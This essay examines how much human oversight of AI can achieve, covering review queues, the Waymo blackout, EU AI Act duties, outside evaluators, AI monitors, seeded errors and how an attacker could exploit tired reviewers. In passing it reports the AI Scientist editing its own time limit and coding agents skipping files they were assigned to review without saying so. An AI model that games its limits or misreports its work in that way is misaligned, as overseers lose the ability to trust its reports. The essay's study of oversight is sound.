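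On tasks involving analysis and writing, people averaged 3.5 without AI and 4.3 with it. Merali also had the models do these tasks alone. The weaker models scored between 3.3 and 3.7, and the strongest scored above 6. People scored about 4.3 with either group, which was higher than the weaker models alone but lower than the strongest. A better model made no measurable difference to the quality of people's work.

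A grade of 5 or more doubled the payment from $15 to $30, so lack of motivation is not an obvious explanation. Someone with one of the best models could usually have earned the bonus by submitting its answer unchanged. Perhaps participants did not recognise how good the answer was, or gave the model poorer instructions than Merali did. They may also have been afraid to copy, since submissions that looked AI-generated could go unpaid.

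The AI still relieved these workers, who did better work in less time than people without it. Each year of progress in the models made the workers about 8 per cent faster. The loss appears only when they are compared with the strongest models working alone.

Participants in the trial did the whole task with a chatbot instead of approving or rejecting a finished draft, so the trial did not test review as a separate step. An average grade is also a poor measure of rare, severe mistakes, which are the usual reason for having a person check. A reviewer who makes 99 reports slightly worse but stops one fatal recommendation may be well worth employing.

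An employer can test this on its own work by comparing three versions of the AI's output: unchecked, only approved or rejected by a checker, and freely rewritten by a checker. If rewriting lowers quality but rejecting catches serious errors, checkers should stop editing for style. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* likewise advises firms to measure how people and AI perform together. One researcher it quotes suggests that where the AI is highly confident, firms may do better to automate the decision and move people to harder cases.

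### When every driverless car asks for help at once

Late checks can be dangerous when the work cannot wait. Waymo employs remote assistants to advise its driverless taxis when their software is uncertain what to do. A car sends a question, an assistant answers, and the car can accept or reject the advice. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the assistants do not steer the cars or watch them continuously.

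On 17 February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars each. Each assistant would have had fewer cars on the road, because some are always parked or charging. The fleet provides over 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 for each hour that an assistant is on duty, so most rides must need little or no help.

Outsiders cannot calculate how busy the assistants are, because Waymo does not publish how often its cars ask for help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that all seven driverless-vehicle companies he questioned refused to disclose this. The report also describes a Waymo car that illegally passed a stopped school bus after an assistant gave it incorrect information. Companies had assured the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but this incident shows that a human check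 can introduce an error that the software fails to catch.

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo (2026) described the effect on its cars in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to a human assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. This worked without notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, the number of requests rose far above normal and answers slowed down. Some cars waited at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 pm.

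Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Not all of these stops involved dark signals, and over 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure probably counts each stop as a separate car. It also reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, that one ambulance lost 40 minutes, and that cars obstructed firefighters at two fires. The surge also slowed Waymo's hotline for emergency crews, and the company once took almost an hour to respond to city officials or emergency staff.

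A comfortable ratio of cars to assistants can quickly become inadequate. In a hypothetical fleet of 800 cars, if each car asks for help once every two hours and each answer takes 30 seconds, the requests create enough work for about 3.3 assistants. If a power cut makes each car ask every ten minutes, the fleet needs 40. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, also noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing a jam could require assistants to free the cars in the right order, not just answer each car's question separately.

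Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. Waymo's statement that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day supports this view. Most cars could evidently handle a dark signal, but the company let them depend on a team that could not answer all their requests in time. It could have withdrawn cars as soon as the queue of requests began to grow, instead of nearly an hour later.

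Waymo has since introduced an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. Waymo can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask for fewer confirmations. This reduces the assistants' workload but removes a human check in unusual conditions. Whether that is safe depends on how often assistants had been stopping cars from making a mistake. Waymo could settle this by publishing the share of requests in which the assistant told the car not to go.

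### Who checks the AI companies

Companies that build AI also need people to check how safely they develop and use it. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company also works with SecureBio and Accenture and is in early talks with others.

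Six people working 40 hours a week, even if they did nothing else, could check fewer than 3,000 AI outputs a week at five minutes each. That is too few to review Anthropic's daily work, but they can examine whether the company's own tests and controls are sound. For that job, access to internal information may matter more than the number of reviewers.

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave an early indication of what outsiders will be able to learn. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was protecting information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR disclosed the redactions and described the kinds of evidence involved. Readers still have to trust the judgement of a very small group, and METR says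 much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR has too few staff, that some of them are socially close to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR. METR acknowledges the social ties. The essay appeared in September, before the team's access began, so it is a prediction about the arrangement. Its point about authority would still apply to a team of sixty, because more evaluators could find more problems but would have no more power to make the company fix them.

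With so few people available, AI will probably have to do much of the monitoring. But an AI monitor may miss some kinds of misbehaviour, so it would be risky for a company to make one its main defence before testing how much it misses.

Even a good monitor needs people to investigate what it flags. Suppose a company's agents carry out a million tasks a day and the monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand. If each false alarm takes ten minutes to investigate, the company needs about 21 people working eight hours a day on false alarms alone. Making the monitor less sensitive would reduce the workload, but it would also miss more misbehaviour.

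### A legal duty to provide overseers

In the European Union, the AI Act will require human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. They include systems that sort emergency calls or decide which ones get help first. Article 14 requires the companies that supply such systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it is malfunctioning;
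- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop the system safely.

When a system identifies someone remotely, such as by face recognition, at least two competent people must generally confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 separately requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

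These duties are not yet in force. Human oversight is among the requirements that lawmakers proposed to postpone, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*. The final amendments moved the start date for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including emergency dispatch, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 as the date for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

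A common objection is that people given such duties may lack the capacity to carry them out. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that policymakers and AI developers treat users as the safety mechanism without giving them the means to do the job. A stop button, for example, does not help someone who cannot tell what an agent has done or when to press it. Users can then take the blame for failures they had no real chance to prevent.

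Checking an agent can also take longer than checking a document, because the agent's final result may look fine even when its method was wrong. Passi and Singh give the example of the AI Scientist, a research system from Sakana AI. When its experiments ran over their time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A reviewer who read only the results could have missed this.

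Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 limits how many cases one overseer may handle. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions a day and a careful check takes five minutes. Checking every decision would take about 83 hours, or more than ten people working eight-hour days. Two well-trained overseers with full authority would have 58 seconds per decision. In most high-risk uses, the law does not require a person to check every decision, so two people might be enough if they examined a well-chosen sample. But an employer could also have them check every decision at 58 seconds each and call it full review. Warning them about over-reliance would not give them more time, and the trial with 44 trained doctors suggests that such awareness offers limited protection.

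Supporters of a legal duty can reply that capacity depends partly on what employers will pay for. Without a duty, an employer that pays for careful checking may lose business to one that does not. Queensland's limit on patients per nurse shows that a law can improve staffing, and deaths fell in the hospitals it covered. However, inspectors could check that limit by counting, whereas Article 14 mainly describes what overseers must be able to do. Regulators could make Article 14 easier to enforce by asking each employer for its expected volume, the measured time per check and the hours of trained staff available.

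Money can't immediately produce experts who take years to train, but an employer can still comply by using the AI for fewer cases, because it controls how much output the AI produces. Passi and Singh similarly advise organisations to assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene. A firm that produces marketing reports would lose little by using less AI. At a dispatch centre where callers would wait 25 minutes without AI, using less of it could also cause harm, so a regulator should compare the risk of lightly checked AI with the risk of leaving those calls unanswered.

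## Deciding which AI outputs people should check

Two overseers who each need five minutes to check an AI decision carefully can check only about a fifth of the 1,000 they face each day, so they need a rule for choosing which. They should review an output when the harm they can expect to prevent matters more than anything else they could do with the time. They can therefore ignore a probable mistake that hardly matters, but should look for an improbable one that could kill someone if they have a real chance of spotting it.

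### What a review costs when other cases are waiting

Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, express the rule as an inequality. A person should review an output when

$$c_{\text{auto}} \ge c_h + \Delta V$$

where *c*_auto is the expected cost of letting the AI's answer stand, *c_h* is the labour cost of one review, and Δ*V* is the cost of making the queue one case longer. Earlier research on when AI should hand a case to a person usually gave review a fixed price, which leaves out Δ*V*.

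Suppose a review takes 5 minutes and costs £4 in wages, and each minute of waiting costs 20p per case. If no other cases are waiting, the review costs £4. If ten are waiting, it also delays each of them by 5 minutes, which adds £10 and brings the total to £14. An output with a 1 per cent chance of causing a £1,000 loss has an expected loss of £10, so it is worth reviewing when the queue is empty but not when ten cases are waiting. The true cost is somewhat higher, because the review also delays cases that arrive before the queue clears.

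If a faulty update doubles the chance of an error, the expected harm rises to £20 and the same output is worth reviewing even with ten cases waiting. The bar for review should therefore rise with the backlog and fall when the AI gets worse. Lowering the bar makes sense only if the extra risk outweighs the extra congestion, since a bad update makes many more outputs eligible for review at once. A service needs some spare reviewer time in good periods to handle such a surge.

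Wang and Rachev also prove that no threshold can make up for having too few reviewers. An employer can work out how many outputs are too risky to release without review, averaged over the AI's good and bad periods. If reviewers cannot handle that many, the employer has to find more reviewers or use the AI less. Otherwise, it must either accept unsafe outputs or let the queue grow for ever.

In the researchers' simulation of content moderation, a moving threshold cost 55 per cent less than a fixed one. That comparison is weak because the fixed threshold was so high that reviewers had almost nothing to do. By a rough calculation from the stated parameters, a fixed threshold that sent 40 per cent of posts to reviewers would have cost about 24 units a minute, slightly less than the 26 reported for the moving one. A fairer comparison is between two moving thresholds, where the one that responded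 to the AI's condition as well as to the backlog cost only 4 per cent less but cut the rate of severe errors from 4.7 to 2.5 per cent.

### Why overloaded reviewers check less

Wang and Rachev assume that reviewers are always right, however busy they are. Bartolucci and Vivo model reviewers who catch more errors the longer they look, with each extra minute adding less than the one before. A reviewer who wants to limit both errors and waiting should then open only the drafts whose chance of containing an error is above

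$$\pi^{*} = \frac{\theta}{\kappa K}$$

Here θ (theta) is the harm that a unit of review time does to the rest of the queue, *K* is the harm done by an error that gets through, and κ (kappa) measures how quickly reviewing removes risk. As the queue grows, θ rises and so does the threshold.

In one numerical example, risky drafts become more common. Checking them takes time, so θ triples and the threshold rises from about 11 to 33 per cent. A draft with a 20 per cent chance of being wrong would have been checked before but now passes unread, even though reviewers are busy only 62 per cent of the time. The parameters are illustrative, so the size of the increase is not a forecast. The formula also implies that reviewers should stop checking a draft once its remaining risk falls to the threshold, so in the riskier period a draft could pass review with a 33 per cent chance of still containing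 an error.

Reviewers who check less are thus not always lazy or too trusting, and telling them to be more careful will do little if the queue stays the same. A manager can lower the threshold for checking a draft by adding reviewers, accepting less work, or giving people tools that help them find errors faster. If another team has to fix the mistakes, reviewers may also skip drafts that the organisation would want them to read.

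Naito cites research on patent examiners suggesting that real reviewers respond to time pressure this way. Examiners get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

### A hundred careful checks or a thousand hurried ones

Suppose an AI system takes 1,000 actions, 10 of which are dangerous, and a reviewer has 500 minutes to check them. If the reviewer checks only the 100 actions that a risk score ranks highest, each gets 5 minutes. Suppose those 100 include 8 of the dangerous actions, and the reviewer catches 90 per cent of those 8, or 7.2 on average. If the reviewer instead checks all 1,000 actions, each gets 30 seconds. The reviewer then sees all 10 dangerous actions but catches only 40 per cent of them, or 4 on average.

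Several changes to the assumptions would reverse the result:

| Assumption | Caught with 100 careful checks | Caught with 1,000 hurried checks |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 7.2 | 4 |
| The top 100 include only 4 dangerous actions | 3.6 | 4 |
| Hurried reviewers catch 75% | 7.2 | 7.5 |
| Careful reviewers catch only 45% | 3.6 | 4 |

The last row is plausible. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught 44 per cent of the errors researchers had planted. If careful reviewers catch so few, hurried ones would probably catch fewer than 40 per cent.

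Counting catches also treats all dangerous actions as equal. With selective review, nobody sees the two that the risk score missed. If one of those could do more harm than the other nine dangerous actions combined, a 40 per cent chance of catching it might be worth more than the three extra catches. The danger is greater if an attacker or the AI itself can make harmful actions look routine.

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated this trade-off with 125 actions by coding agents, such as deleting files or deploying software. An AI model scored most of the actions for risk, and a simulated reviewer checked those that scored above a threshold. The reviewer was fully reliable for a set number of reviews, then became 2 percentage points less reliable with each additional one, down to a minimum of 20 per cent.

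| Reviews before tiring | Best share to send | Dangerous actions that got through at that share | Dangerous actions that got through when all went to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed the tiring curve rather than measured it, so the simulation shows what would follow if people tired this way. The best shares are also a poor guide for a real service. By Turan's labels, 83 of the 125 actions were dangerous, so it made sense to send 80 of them to a reviewer who began to tire after 25. Where danger is rare, the best share is probably much lower.

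The same simulation suggests that an attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. When the system sent 88 per cent of routine actions for review, adding 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40 per cent chance of success. When it sent only 26 per cent, the attack always failed until the attacker had added about 100.

### What each option assumes

An employer with too few reviewers has several options and can combine them.

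| Option | What it assumes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | The score ranks dangerous outputs above safe ones | Dangerous outputs that look safe go out unread |
| Random samples | Finding a fault late still helps | Most individual errors get through, and rare ones seldom turn up |
| A cap on volume | The work can wait, or can go elsewhere | A backlog builds up outside the cap |
| AI checking AI | The checker makes different mistakes from the AI it checks | Both miss the same error |
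| More reviewers | Training can keep pace with the volume of work | Output grows faster than the team |
| Deploying less | Doing without the AI is no more dangerous | People wait, or go without help |

Risk tiers depend on how well a system can identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone had developed kidney injury after a scan. Each system gave an answer and a confidence percentage, and the least confident answers would go to a clinician. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 had similar accuracy, at 72.8 and 72.5 per cent. But to meet a 76 per cent reliability target, GPT-5.4 needed a person to review 39.2 per cent of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed 29.6 per cent.

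Sonnet 5 needed less review because its confidence was a better indicator of whether its answers were right. Given one right answer and one wrong one, it was more confident in the right one 68 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for GPT-5.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and no threshold met the researchers' standard unless it sent every case to a person. Newer models have replaced all three, but a buyer can run the same test on a current one. The estimates of how much review each system needed rely on an untested assumption that clinicians would resolve 90 per cent of the cases they received. If clinicians did worse, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 would need more review or might not meet the standard at all.

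The right share to review also varies by type of case. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) tested a model that picks out facts from police reports of road crashes. For 90 per cent of the model's positive findings to be right, 6 of 16 kinds of fact needed no human review, but people had to review 72 per cent of the findings that a driver was going the wrong way. A single threshold for all types would waste time on some and miss errors in others. Singh and colleagues found that their prediction sets contained the right answer for rare, high-stakes cases 62 percentage points more often, on average, when each class had its own threshold than when all classes shared one.

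People who check only the cases that a risk score flags can miss kinds of error that even a good score cannot detect. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on US food benefits. When staff reviewed only the cases that the AI flagged, 21 jurisdictions met the target for payment errors, even if the AI caught every error of the kinds it could detect. When staff also carried out ordinary reviews of other cases, 25 jurisdictions met the target, even though the AI caught only 60 per cent of the detectable errors.

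In the invented example, the reviewer could spend 90 of the 100 careful checks on the riskiest actions and 10 on a random sample of the rest. The sample would hardly ever catch a dangerous action in any one batch. But after 100 batches the reviewer would have examined 1,000 supposedly safe actions, enough to notice if one in 100 was dangerous rather than the one in 450 the employer expected.

### Limiting the volume, or adding reviewers

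Naito proposes capping the time reviewers spend, such as at 100 hours a week for a team. Reviewers give each item the time it needs, and unfinished work waits until the following week. This protects the quality of review but does not guarantee prompt answers. If submissions keep growing, the institution must either let the backlog grow or accept a shrinking share of them for review.

Naito would decide what gets in by counting features such as pages and patent claims, because judging the content would use up the reviewers' time that the cap is meant to protect. Such limits can meet strong resistance. In 2007 the US patent office adopted a rule that allowed applicants 25 claims as of right, but withdrew it two years later after a court challenge. A company that runs its own AI agents has an easier task, since it can stop them from starting new work whenever the review queue is full.

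Training more reviewers works well if demand is steady. But Naito calculates that if AI output grows by 30 per cent a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by only 2.6 years. Caps also have limits. In a simulation with assumed growth rates, Naito's whole scheme delayed overload by a median of three years compared with better supervision alone.

New reviewers also need to learn what to look for. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. The participants felt confident but missed hidden defects, because they ran general checks instead of tests designed to reveal a particular fault.

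Deploying less AI is the surest way to reduce the amount that needs checking, provided that nobody goes without urgent help as a result.

### When AI checks AI

If two checkers each miss 10 per cent of errors independently, 1 error in 100 gets past both. If they miss the same errors, 10 in 100 still get through. An employer therefore needs to know how much the checkers' mistakes overlap, as well as how accurate each checker is.

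Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best single system caught 71 errors and all the systems together caught 93, so they did not all miss the same errors. In all seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information from the paper. Litvak did not measure false alarms, which could take up a lot of human time if an employer pooled the findings of many systems.

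An AI checker also has to examine the evidence. Lijo had Claude Sonnet 5.5 check drafts that each contained one wrong figure from a company's accounts, and limited how many figures it could look up. It caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32 per cent with one, 48 per cent with three and all of them with nine. A record that "AI reviewed this" means little unless it also shows what the AI looked at, and the AI's account of what it checked may be unreliable. In another study that Wang and colleagues cite, coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68 per cent of runs, and in most of those runs they did not disclose it.

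At AI companies, people already see very little of what AI monitors examine. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of them after further AI filtering. If the filter and the agents share a blind spot, human reviewers will not see the problem, however skilled they are. Pistillo and colleagues work at Apollo Research, which has tested monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI by planting failures in agents' work. They found no published test of the people who review what the monitors pass on.

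### Detecting nominal review

The simplest way to spot reviewers who approve work without reading it is to check how long they spend on each item. A reviewer who approves a 20-page report in a minute has not read it, and one who spends the same few seconds on short and long reports is probably not reading them either. Average times can hide these quick approvals, so a manager should look at the fastest ones, especially near the end of a shift.

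A low override rate can mean that reviewers have stopped checking or that the AI is very good. Independent audits can help tell which. If experts find serious errors in 4 per cent of the AI's outputs before review, and reviewers change only 0.5 per cent of outputs, the reviewers are catching at most one serious error in eight. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends also recording how often reviewers change outputs that were already correct. Without that measure, a reviewer who rejected every output would appear to perform perfectly.

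Queue age, or how long cases have been waiting, shows whether review comes early enough to prevent harm. Pistillo and colleagues would measure the delay from the AI's action to the flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to a fix. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A dashboard that measured only the time until review began would have missed most of the delay. If queue age falls suddenly with no extra staff and no drop in cases, reviewers may have started approving cases without looking at them.

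Managers can directly test whether reviewers catch problems by planting known mistakes, called seeded errors, in the work they review. Pistillo and colleagues point out that US airport security projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray feeds, and that clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator already knows. They recommend planting flaws across all of an AI's activity, including the part that people do not normally see, to measure how many get past the monitors and reviewers together. A separate test of the flagged cases can then show how well the reviewers perform on their own.

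The system has to block every seeded error from taking effect, even if the reviewer approves it. The seeded errors should include omissions and subtle mistakes as well as obvious ones. In *EduPanel*, experts caught 55 per cent of seeded errors when the AI's rating was off by four points, but only 29 per cent when it was off by two. They also seldom changed their own ratings after doubting the AI's, so a test should count the reviewer's final decision as well as whether they had doubts.

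A small test gives only a rough estimate. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 45 to 74 per cent. The test also probably overstates how well they usually do, because people take more care when they suspect a test, and they tend to catch more errors when planting has made errors more common. To replace Turan's assumed curve with a measured one, a manager can plant errors of similar difficulty at different times and workloads and see where the catch rate starts to fall.

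### Whether to remove a check that no longer works

Suppose two reviewers approve 1,000 AI outputs a day but catch only 5 per cent of the serious errors planted as a test. The case for removing the check is that it costs two salaries and delays every output while giving a false sense of safety. Developers may test less because they expect the reviewers to catch what they miss, and the reviewers may take the blame for errors they had no time to find. In their combined 16 hours a day, the reviewers could instead check 192 outputs carefully, at five minutes each.

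Reviewers who catch only 5 per cent of the AI's serious mistakes may still be worth keeping. If the AI makes ten such mistakes a day, the reviewers stop one every two days, which could easily justify their salaries if the mistakes kill people. They may also notice unfamiliar problems that nobody thought to plant as tests. Once they leave, the employer loses people who know the work and could take over if the AI failed.

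Naito points out that total errors rise if the number of decisions grows faster than the error rate falls, so showing that the AI makes fewer errors per decision than people would not settle the matter.

Before deciding whether to keep a human check that fails, the employer should find out whether its own understaffing is the cause. It can give the same reviewers a fifth as many outputs for a month and repeat the test with planted errors. If they now catch most of the errors, the employer should keep them and send them fewer, better-chosen cases. If they still catch almost none, more time will not help, and the employer should retrain them or replace the check with a safeguard that passes the same test. Until the retrained reviewers or the replacement pass, the AI should not take irreversible actions.
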